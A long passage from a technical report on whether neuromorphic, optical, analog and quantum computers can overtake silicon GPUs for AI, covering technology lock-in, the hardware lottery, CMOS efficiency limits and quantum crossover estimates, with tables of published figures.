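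AI chips fit part of Arthur's model well, because each GPU sold brings in money for research and gives programmers another reason to learn CUDA. But in the model, buyers can't wait for a better product, and nobody owns the technologies, so no company can sell a rival technology at a loss to get it started. Real companies can, and some can also be their own customers, as Google and Amazon are when they design AI chips largely for their own data centres. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out.

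### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also determine which research ideas succeed. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to matrix multiplication, which made training networks with many layers impractical. Several of the specialised machines of the time, including the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to logic programming, which was used in a rival approach to AI. Training many-layered networks became practical only after researchers tried GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another paper reported doing the same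 task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

GPUs may now be holding back other ideas in AI. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about transformers, the network design behind most of today's language models. Text diffusion, another way to generate text, might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

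If the developers of a new kind of chip run transformers on it, they are competing at a task that researchers developed on GPUs. If they use an algorithm that suits the new chip better, they have to show both that the chip works and that the algorithm is as good as one that thousands of people have spent years improving.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers work on algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, partly because this would give manufacturers a market to build for. But Hooker points out that hardware pays off only if it is used for more than about three years, so most chip designers prefer to support models that are already popular.

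### Challengers that failed

Superconducting computers have lost to silicon twice. Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, but they need extreme cold. In the early 1960s General Electric and most of its competitors gave up on the cryotron, an early superconducting switch. One participant recalled in Physics Today that cryotrons were clearly finished once silicon integrated circuits could work in large arrays at room temperature.

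IBM tried again with Josephson junctions, a much faster kind of superconducting switch. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will the NSA Finally Build Its Superconducting Spy Computer?*, the programme ran for more than ten years and cost about $250 million at recent prices. IBM closed it in 1983 without finishing a computer. The engineers had made great progress, but executives weren't convinced that the eventual machine could compete with the silicon computers they expected to exist by then.

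Japanese laboratories kept working on Josephson computers. Tech Monitor reported that Fujitsu had built a small Josephson processor 25 times faster than its silicon counterparts, and later described a complete four-chip computer from Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory. The laboratory claimed that it ran a billion instructions a second on a fraction of the usual power. If silicon improves by 40% a year, it closes a 25-fold gap in about nine and a half years. Nobody turned either machine into a commercial rival to silicon in that time.

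Gallium arsenide looked more practical, since it works at room temperature and electrons move through it faster than through silicon. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the lock-in paper, listed it as a current competitor to silicon in fast chips. But gallium arsenide wafers are brittle and expensive. Silicon transistors are also easy to manufacture in large part because silicon forms a good insulating oxide, which gallium arsenide doesn't. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used gallium arsenide anyway for the Cray-3. His company delivered one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide did better in mobile phones' radio chips, which need speed but not millions of transistors.

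Optical computing was similarly hard to scale. Bell Labs demonstrated a digital optical processor in 1990, but one beam of light does not easily switch another, and optical switches needed more space and energy than transistors. Light has been far more successful at carrying data through glass fibre.

In each case the new switch was fast, or at least promised to be. But its developers couldn't make enormous numbers of them cheaply, and silicon manufacturers were getting better at doing that with their own switches.

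### Challengers that succeeded

Transistors did replace vacuum tubes. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and early ones were expensive and in some ways worse than tubes. Hearing-aid makers still bought them in the early 1950s because they were small and ran on much smaller batteries. Those customers and the armed forces paid for transistors before they were good and cheap enough for most computers. According to Hooker, vacuum tubes were likewise already common in radio and radar when wartime codebreakers used them to build computing machines.

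GPUs displaced CPUs for neural networks after video gamers had paid for their early development. Gamers bought new Nvidia GPUs every few years, whether or not the chips were good for AI. The Connection Machine also did many calculations at once, but its maker, Thinking Machines, depended on money from the US military research agency DARPA and went bankrupt when that money ran out.

The successful challengers first sold to people whom the existing technology served badly. Those customers paid for years of improvement before the challengers had to beat the existing technology at its main job. A tenfold advantage in a laboratory helps a challenger less than having customers who will buy an early version.

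GPUs also had an advantage that an optical or superconducting chip would lack. They are silicon chips, so their makers could use the same factories as CPU makers and benefit from the same manufacturing improvements. Of these successes since the war, only the transistor changed the physics of the computer, and it came when the industry was tiny. One case is not much evidence about what it would take to displace silicon now.

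### How far can silicon go?

The moving-target argument stops working if the target stops moving. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more calculation per unit of energy is possible with CMOS, the technology in nearly all modern processors. They divide the energy of a calculation into two parts:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

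The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. The second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires and V is the voltage. The estimate uses many random draws from a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit calculation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

The central estimate for the limit on conventional chips' energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit calculations per joule. A 16-bit calculation should take about 16 times as much energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit calculations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU released in 2022, performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large, and one standard deviation in either direction gives a range from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold.

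A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit arithmetic, which would bring GPUs to the limit around 2043. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the best GPUs have doubled their 16-bit efficiency every 1.57 years, which would bring them to the limit around 2034. So conventional chips could keep improving rapidly for another eight years or more, though the rate may well fall as they approach the limit.

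Engineers have also overcome predicted limits before. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that leaking current would become the main use of power in processors by the end of the decade. That didn't happen, and in the 2010s chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a new shape of transistor that leaks far less.

But Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to conventional (CMOS) designs. It excludes optical connections, analog computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. These technologies could in principle keep improving after CMOS has stopped.

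However, a more energy-efficient chip may not save its owner much money. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. A rival that cost the same and used no electricity would have saved only 9% of the total. This calculation leaves out cooling and assumes that a data centre can get as much power as it needs. Energy will matter more if chips become cheap.

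### The decline of general-purpose chips

Thompson and Spanuth think the cycle of sales and improvement can also run backwards. As CPUs improve more slowly, big users move to specialised chips that do fewer things but do them better. That leaves fewer customers to pay for better CPUs, so CPUs improve even more slowly and more users leave. In the 2021 version of their paper, they describe computing as splitting into a "fast lane" of applications with powerful specialised processors and a "slow lane" of applications stuck with CPUs.

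The shift to specialised chips helps AI for now, but GPUs could lose customers to more specialised chips, just as CPUs did. In Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e did about 2.5 times as much calculation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is that Google gets its chips at close to manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit.

Conventional computing would stay ahead even if TPUs replaced GPUs, because TPUs are also silicon chips. But the split may help new paradigms. A new kind of computer could succeed in AI by running one kind of network very well, if enough people used that network, whereas a challenger to the CPU had to run every kind of program.

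### Are GPU gains nearly exhausted?

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks GPUs have almost stopped improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, he says their performance for the money peaked around 2018 and the gains since then came from features that engineers can add only once, such as tensor cores, faster memory and arithmetic with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles a chip's speed, and going from 8 to 4 doubles it again, but Dettmers thinks any further step would lose as much as it gained. He also expects improvements in how companies arrange chips in racks and data centres to run out soon, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

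Dettmers's underlying reason is that computers have to move data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less for fetching a number from a distant part of the chip or from separate memory. Adding arithmetic capacity then doesn't help, because memory can't supply data fast enough, a limit known as the memory wall. He also considers the transformer close to the physical optimum, so he doesn't expect a better algorithm to overcome these hardware limits.

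Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he thinks developers leave much of the capacity of current chips unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. Together AI has a commercial interest in saying so, but using that spare capacity doesn't require new chips. If Fu is right, a new kind of computer has to outperform GPUs whose software is also improving.

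The sales data count against Dettmers's claim about 2018. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's calculations per second by the number of bits in each calculation, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the bits leaves the result unchanged. Even by this measure, the GB300 of 2025 does about 37 times as much per dollar as the P100 of 2016. The P100 had no tensor cores, which were a one-off gain, so Dettmers could fairly object to that comparison. But the H100 had them, and the GB300 does nearly three times as much per dollar as the H100 did in 2023.

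Some of that gain may also be hard to repeat. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a GPU's speed, but on Nvidia's B300, 4-bit arithmetic is about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI's adjustment for the number of bits would remove only part of such a jump.

Dettmers has a much better case on memory. If the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured continue for ten years, a dollar will buy about 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice as much memory bandwidth. Some AI work depends mainly on bandwidth. A language model generating text, for example, has to fetch its connection strengths from memory repeatedly. GPUs are improving slowly at that kind of work, so a chip that stored data next to the circuits that do the arithmetic could stay ahead of them for a long time.

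## How close are neuromorphic, optical and analog chips to matching GPUs?

Neuromorphic and analog chips keep data next to the circuits that use it, which reduces data movement, the area where GPUs are improving most slowly. Optical chips mainly offer more efficient arithmetic, which GPUs are also improving quickly. Working chips of all three kinds exist, and some beat a GPU on a small task, but none has run a language model close to the size of the leading ones.

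### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip does work only when it has a signal to process. Loihi 2, Intel's research chip, has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. A core sends a message, called a spike or event, only when it has a nonzero value to pass on.

A neural network multiplies each value by a set of weights (its connection strengths). If the value is zero, the chip can skip the multiplications and doesn't need to fetch the weights from memory. If 80% of the values are zero, only a fifth of the work remains, so an ideal chip would run five times faster. GPUs gain little from this, because their circuits perform the same operation on neighbouring data at the same time, and the zeros appear in unpredictable places.

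Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the chip. They compared it with models on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt device for uses outside data centres. Here are their figures for writing text in sequences of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

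| Model and chip | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370M model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 |
| Same model on an H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 |
| 370M transformer on an H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 |
| Qwen2, 500M, on a Jetson | 13.4 | 791 |

The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from an unfinished implementation. The comparison also puts the H100 at a disadvantage, because it handled one request at a time. In a data centre it would handle many together and fetch the weights once for all of them. A GPU can read a prompt in parallel even for a single user, and at this task the H100 was faster than Loihi 2 at every length tested and used less energy on long prompts. The Jetson is a fairer comparison, and Loihi 2 was three times as fast on about half the energy. But the Qwen model averaged 51% on a set of language tests, against just under 40% for the model that Abreu and colleagues adapted.

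Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, retrained the same model to produce many more zeros, so that only 20% of the multiplications remain. They calculated that this would make it 5.4 times faster on Loihi 2, with a factor of 5 from doing fewer multiplications and about 7% more from sending fewer messages between chips. They based the calculation on measurements of the original model and did not run the new one there. The retrained model's average test score was about two points lower.

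They also project up to 37 times the throughput of the Jetson, but that figure is for reading a 500-token prompt, which leaves much of the Jetson idle. By their numbers, the advantage is about 6 times for reading an 8,000-token prompt and about 15 times for generating text.

Model size is a bigger problem, because the 370-million-weight model took 24 chips. At that rate, all 1,152 chips in Hala Point, Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, would hold about 18 billion weights.

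Moving data in and out of a chip can also use more energy than the computing. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) tested SpiNNaker2, another neuromorphic chip, on a small spiking network. Each step took 5 to 12 microseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds on a consumer GPU. But communicating with the chip used 10 to 100 times as much energy as communicating with the CPU and GPU systems.

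Sometimes there is no saving to lose. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025), which looks for faults in metal 3D printing, estimates 0.6 microjoules per decision on a GPU, 0.8 on Loihi and 22 on SpiNNaker2. (These come from published energy costs per operation, so they leave out much of what a real system uses.)

Spiking models are also at a disadvantage in the hardware lottery because they run slowly on GPUs. On an RTX 2080 Ti, an old consumer GPU, the spiking language model in *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) generated 23 tokens a second, while a GPT-2 model of similar size generated 92. A researcher without a neuromorphic chip would have little reason to keep working on the spiking model.

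### IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole is a borderline case. Like a brain, it keeps memory and computing together, but it is an ordinary digital chip and counts as conventional computing. The chips hold the whole neural network in their own memory, so they never fetch weights from outside.

But each NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, while a Rubin GPU has up to 1,300 times as much. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 84 cards to run one copy of an 8-billion-weight model. Their rack of 288 cards runs three copies on 30 kilowatts, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. If each copy serves 28 users, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second, or about one per joule.

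Sixteen of IBM's NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-weight model at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. That is about 24 millijoules per token, a seventeenth of what Loihi 2 used on a model an eighth of the size. The real difference is smaller, because NorthPole served many users at once, which lowers the energy used per token, while Loihi 2 served only one. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), NorthPole is also up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on vision tasks, even though its 12-nanometre manufacturing process is several generations behind the H100's.

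### Optical chips

An optical chip can multiply by dimming a beam of light. The beam's brightness represents one number, and the fraction of light that a modulator lets through represents the other. A detector adds up the beams that reach it. The chip therefore does a whole grid of multiplications in the time light takes to cross it.

The light itself needs very little energy. *Single-Shot Matrix-Matrix Multiplication Optical Tensor Processor for Deep Learning* (2025) reports about 20 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) per multiplication, on a network with 292,616 weights. An H100 at its peak uses about 700,000 attojoules for a 16-bit operation.

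The electronics use up most of this saving. Converters have to turn digital numbers into voltages for the modulators, then turn the detectors' output back into digital numbers. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built an optical chip with nine inputs and three outputs. They put its efficiency at 0.022 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200. Converters and amplifiers account for most of the optical chip's energy use.

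A larger chip spreads the converters' energy use over more multiplications. An n × n grid does n² multiplications but needs only about 2n channels of converters. Meyer and colleagues' chip does 27 multiplications with 12 channels, or 2.25 per channel, while a 128 × 128 grid would do 64 per channel. If nothing else changed, the larger grid would be 28 times as efficient, at about 0.6 trillion operations per joule. Matching the H200 would take a grid of roughly 1,150 × 1,150. Better converters would reduce the size needed, but light lost in the chip would increase it.

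The company Lightmatter has built a processor with four 128 × 128 grids, and its efficiency is close to this estimate. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion operations a second at about 80 watts, or 0.82 trillion per joule. The H100 GPU, from 2022, does about 1.4 trillion per joule in 16-bit arithmetic.

The chip's main achievement was precision. Analog signals can't represent very large and very small numbers at once, so Lightmatter's engineers scale each block of numbers by its largest member before the optical step and undo the scaling afterwards. They also amplify the result before converting it to digital form, so that small differences aren't rounded away. The chip ran an image classifier, an Atari-playing network and the language model BERT without retraining. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026)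 reports that a network kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy on a standard image test. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists one text generator, NanoGPT, a toy model that imitates Shakespeare.

Meyer and colleagues' chip, which lacked such measures, gave answers that were off by 19% on average. Repeating each calculation four times and averaging the results cut the error to 11%, but also cut the speed to a quarter. Even then, the chip classified only 72% of 400 small colour photographs correctly.

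In April 2025, Lightelligence described its chip, PACE, in the same issue of *Nature* as Lightmatter's. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports that PACE can do a multiplication by a 64 × 64 matrix in as little as 3 nanoseconds. The team tested it on Ising problems, which involve finding the best setting for many linked yes-or-no choices. PACE found solutions about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs, because each step depends on the one before and a short delay therefore matters more than total throughput. Liu and colleagues, who work at Lightelligence, cite this result.

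The efficiency figures for these chips depend heavily on what the developers count. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives figures for PACE and for Taichi, another optical chip, and Meyer and colleagues give the two electronic ones:

| Hardware | Trillion operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taichi | 160 | The optical chip alone |
| PACE | 4.21 | Packaged system without the laser |
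| PACE | 2.38 | Packaged system with the laser |
| Analog electronic chips | 1.74–9.34 | Depends on the task |
| Nvidia H200 | 5.65 | 8-bit, with a feature that skips regularly spaced zeros |

Without that feature, the H200's figure is about half as high, so PACE comes close to it. But an 8-billion-weight model has about two million times as many weights as PACE's grid can hold. The system would have to fetch those weights from memory and load them into the grid, so computing with light would not ease the memory wall.

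Many larger claims come from comparisons with old GPUs. *What is next for LLMs?* finds optical chips ahead by orders of magnitude, but its Nvidia baseline is 0.63 trillion operations per joule, a ninth of the H200's figure. techdatorom's *Chinese researchers develop optical AI chip outperforming Nvidia A100* (2025) reports that a chip called LightGen achieved a hundredfold gain over the A100, released in 2020, on certain image-generation tasks.

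### Analog in-memory chips

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell, such as its conductance, and compute without moving the weights. A voltage representing the input produces a current through the cell equal to voltage times conductance, which multiplies the input by the weight. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire.

However, the cells are noisy, and the chip still needs converters. In designs that use very uniform metal capacitors, rounding in the converters limits precision more than noise does, according to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026).

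Noise is particularly harmful to language models that write one token at a time, because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds and can leave uncertain words until later. In tests that used a cluster of 16 analog chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as models that write one token at a time. Text diffusion runs inefficiently on today's hardware, so analog chips might suit it better.

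Attention, the step in which a transformer compares each new token with earlier ones, is harder still. It needs a store of intermediate results that changes with every token, and many analog memories are slow to write and wear out. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit design that uses quickly written capacitors instead. The circuit would do the attention step of GPT-2 100 times faster than an H100 GPU and with 70,000 times less energy.

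Those figures come from circuit simulations and cover only attention. If attention took half of a model's energy, the circuit could at most halve the total. Digital control uses about 4 of the simulated 6.1 nanojoules per token.

Most work on analog chips has used small models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier studies used language models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

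Thermodynamic computers use noise to compute. Their circuits fluctuate randomly and settle into likely states, which could suit AI models that generate images from noise. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which a thermodynamic computer needs between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) describes a related machine that has been built. But *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), which has a co-author at the thermodynamic computing company Normal Computing, treats the efficiency advantage as a hypothesis.

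### Running a model is easier than training one

Nearly all of these results are for inference. A trained model's weights stay fixed, so an analog chip can load them once, and many networks tolerate small errors. Training, by contrast, repeatedly changes the weights by tiny amounts and sends error signals backwards through the network.

Suppose an analog cell can hold 32 levels between −1 and 1. The gap between levels is about 0.065, so an update of 0.001 is too small to write. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) address this in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* by saving up small updates until they are large enough to write. They tested this on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, under the kinds of noise that analog chips produce. But they kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of additional ones, which is much easier than training a model from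 scratch.

Optical chips have trouble with negative numbers, including some of the error signals used in training, because light can't have negative brightness. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a chip that multiplies positive and negative numbers directly and supports training. But its language-model test was inference with BERT-mini, a very small model.

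These chips could therefore take over some inference while companies continue to train on GPUs. That would still help AI developers, since they could use more of their GPUs for training.

### The prospects for a breakthrough

AI's shift to lower precision is a good argument for optimism about optical chips. Lightmatter points out that AI has moved from 32-bit arithmetic to as few as 4 bits, while the energy optical computing needs rises at least exponentially with precision. Each bit removed therefore greatly reduces the energy an optical chip needs.

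Energy may also become more important if data centres can't get bigger power connections. DeBole and colleagues expect single sites to need a gigawatt or more. A site that can't get more power could earn more from a chip that does more work per watt, even if the chip were expensive.

Small devices look like the best opportunity for alternatives to GPUs. Speck, a neuromorphic vision chip, uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026). Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip, took an estimated 99 milliseconds to start replying to a 500-token prompt, compared with 659 milliseconds for a model on Nvidia's Jetson, a small GPU computer. Makers of battery-powered sensors are in a somewhat similar position to the hearing-aid makers who bought early transistors, because the existing technology doesn't suit their products.

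Sceptics can cite Lightmatter's own account that moving data takes at least as much time and energy as computing. If so, eliminating the time and energy used for arithmetic would at most double a system's efficiency. Liu and colleagues are enthusiastic about optical chips but list unsolved problems with manufacturing yield, packaging and long-term precision, and with software written for digital chips.

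Optical chips may not be improving fast enough to catch up with GPUs either. Lightelligence (2026) says it released PACE in 2021 and followed it in March 2025 with Tianshu, a plug-in card with a 128 × 128 grid. Tianshu does four times as many multiplications per cycle as PACE, and a fourfold increase in about four years is roughly 41% a year. That is almost the same as the growth in GPU calculation per dollar, and optical chips have to improve faster than GPUs to catch up, though grid size is only a rough guide to performance.

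### Products and optical links

A few optical processors are on the market. Lightelligence's Tianshu fits into existing servers, and the company says the processor has run complex commercial models and responded faster than GPUs on specific algorithms. The Milo Way's *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026) reports that the German company Q.ANT sells a rack-mounted optical processor and claims it has 50 times the performance of GPUs on complex AI work while using a thirtieth of the energy, but no GPU or model is named for the comparison. NorthPole and Loihi 2 are still research hardware.

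Lightmatter now describes its optical processor as a look at future technology and says it is "fully committed" to connecting millions of chips with light. Its Passage product carries up to 114 trillion bits a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists Passage as an early product but classifies several optical processors as research.

Light is easier to use for links than for arithmetic. A detector at the end of a link only has to distinguish one digital signal from another, whereas an optical multiplier has to measure brightness precisely. Customers who adopt optical links can also keep their GPUs and software. If optical links succeed, they will make large groups of GPUs faster and therefore harder for optical processors to beat.

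## When would a quantum computer overtake a classical one, and would that speed up AI?

Optical and analog chips are meant to do the same multiplications as a GPU using less energy. A quantum computer can instead solve certain problems in far fewer steps, but each step takes much longer than on an ordinary (classical) computer. It is faster overall only if the reduction in steps outweighs the extra time per step, which depends a great deal on the problem.

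### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of the two. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each possible string of n bits, so 50 qubits need about 10¹⁵. But measuring the qubits gives just one of those strings, at random. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers mostly cancel out, so that the measurement probably gives a right one. People know how to do this for only some problems. Orzel (2025), in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, points out that a quantum computer could run any ordinary program, but would be about as useful for this as a bag of pennies, which could also run any ordinary program.

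Heat and vibration easily disturb qubits and cause errors. To protect the information, engineers spread it over many physical qubits, which together form one logical qubit, and repeatedly check for errors. Adding physical qubits lets them correct more errors but also creates more places for errors to occur. It helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual formula:

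logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here d is the code distance, a measure of how much redundancy the logical qubit has. If p is a twelfth of the threshold, raising d by 2 makes logical errors 12 times rarer.

### The crossover point

The best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's, finds the prime factors of a large number. The steps it needs grow roughly with the square or cube of the number's length, while those needed by the best practical classical algorithm grow almost exponentially. Quantum computers have a similar exponential advantage in simulating molecules and other quantum systems, but few other useful problems are known to offer one.

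Quadratic speedups are smaller and much more common. Grover's algorithm, for example, searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so it needs only a million steps to search a trillion possibilities. Suppose a classical step takes time t and a quantum step takes C times as long. The quantum computer is faster when

√N × C × t < N × t, which means N > C²

Here is what that requires if the classical computer does a billion steps a second:

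| C | Classical steps at the crossover | Classical running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 116 days |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | about 3,000 years |

At the crossover, the two machines take the same time. The quantum computer becomes ten times faster when the problem is 100 times larger than at the crossover. With C at 10⁶, a search of that size takes the classical computer 28 hours and the quantum computer nearly three.

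C matters much less when the speedup is exponential. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ classical steps but only n³ quantum steps. The quantum computer is faster from n = 36 if C is 10⁶, and from n = 51 if C is 10¹⁰.

The same difference determines how much the crossover rises as classical chips improve. If they improve by 40% a year and quantum computers get no faster, C rises 5.4-fold in five years. The crossover for a quadratic speedup then rises 29-fold, while in the exponential example it moves from 51 to 53.

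### How large is C?

Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, estimate C at about a million, assuming that a classical processor is 10,000 times faster per step and that error correction takes about 100 physical operations for each logical one. They compare a quantum computer with a classical computer that costs about the same, since a buyer has no reason to care whether the quantum computer beats the world's best supercomputer. The quantum computer must also be big enough to run the problem.

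One example from Choi and colleagues is searching a DNA library for a short sequence. With C at a million, Grover's algorithm is faster than a classical search only if the library has more than 10¹² letters, which is about a thousand human genomes. Numbering that many positions takes 40 logical qubits. At 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, that is 40,000 physical qubits, which they expected IBM to reach by 2026 or 2027 if its machines kept growing exponentially. That looks too optimistic, since the IBM chip in a September 2026 benchmark of leading machines had 156 physical qubits.

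The computer must also load the DNA. Reading 10¹² letters takes 10¹² steps, which cancels the speedup unless the user runs many searches on the same data. Grover's algorithm suits problems where a short formula generates the possibilities, because the computer then has almost nothing to load. One example is a puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices, which has about a trillion possible answers.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, find a much larger gap, more than 10¹⁰, even with assumptions that favor the quantum computer. They assume a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits that can all operate at once, taking 10 microseconds per operation. It would do about 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second, while a custom classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100 GPU could do 550 trillion.

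The two estimates differ mainly because Choi and colleagues start from the speed of single steps, while Hoefler and colleagues count everything a chip can do in parallel. That chip is far faster than the billion steps a second in the table above, so the wait is shorter than 3,000 years. The two machines tie after about two months of computing if checking each possibility takes one 16-bit multiplication, and after about 160 years if it takes a thousand.

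Hoefler and colleagues wanted a crossover within a million seconds, a little under two weeks, and worked out how complicated each check could be:

| Speedup | 16-bit operations allowed per check | Binary operations allowed per check |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 68 |
| Cubic | 45,800 | 12.5 million |
| Quartic | 2.8 million | 712 million |

Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quadratic speedups aren't enough. The classical chip would lose much of its advantage if each check had to run one operation at a time, a case they call extremely unrealistic. Even then, a quantum computer could overtake it only if each check contained no more than a few thousand operations.

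### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, which Live Science's *'This is easily the most powerful quantum computer on Earth'* describes, has 98 physical qubits, each a charged barium atom. Lasers and electric fields control and move the atoms, so any two of them can interact. In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues reported record results from Helios. They stored information in logical qubits of three sizes, checked for errors 20 times, and then measured whether the information had survived:

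| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Each increase in distance cut the error rate about twelvefold. The last figure is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. Google's Willow chip had 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

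These results allow a rough estimate of the size of a useful machine. Common encryption keys depend on the difficulty of factoring 2048-bit numbers. A leading algorithm for doing so would need 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 million of the most resource-intensive operations, which gives the logical qubits roughly a trillion chances to fail. If errors keep falling twelvefold, distance 21 would be enough. Each logical qubit would then use about 660 physical qubits, for a total of around 925,000, not counting the extra qubits that prepare the resource-intensive operations. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the study, likewise said in Quantinuum (2026), the company's October announcement, that a useful machine might need fewer than a million qubits.

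Other codes may need fewer physical qubits. A month earlier, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reported Helios tests of a code that stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, though with more errors.

Storing information is also easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues ran some logical operations with about 70 errors per million, compared with 950 on unprotected qubits. But classical computers can simulate operations of this type efficiently. A useful quantum computer also needs a harder type, called T gates, which require it to work out which errors have occurred before the calculation finishes. In the October test, the team did this step, called decoding, afterwards.

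GPUs can help with decoding. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks as decoders. On an H100 GPU, the networks took about half a millisecond or less per round, fast enough to keep up with Helios. They were less accurate than the best slow decoder, so each increase in distance made errors only seven or eight times rarer. On December 2, 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced that GPUs had decoded errors during a live calculation on Helios that included the harder operations. The calculation stopped seven times while the GPUs computed the next step. At least for this company, better GPUs therefore improve quantum computers too. Quantinuum plans to deliver Apollo, its first fully fault-tolerant computer, in 2029.

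But Helios is slow. The neural networks decoded about ten times faster than Helios checks for errors, which suggests that each round of checking takes several milliseconds. Hoefler and colleagues assumed that a logical operation takes 10 microseconds. A machine as slow as Helios would therefore have a C a few hundred times larger than theirs.

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the largest random calculation that each machine could run reliably, and how fast it ran. They also converted two useful problems into the same units. In one, chemists want to calculate the energy of FeMoco, part of an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia.

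| Machine or problem | Operations | Operations per second |
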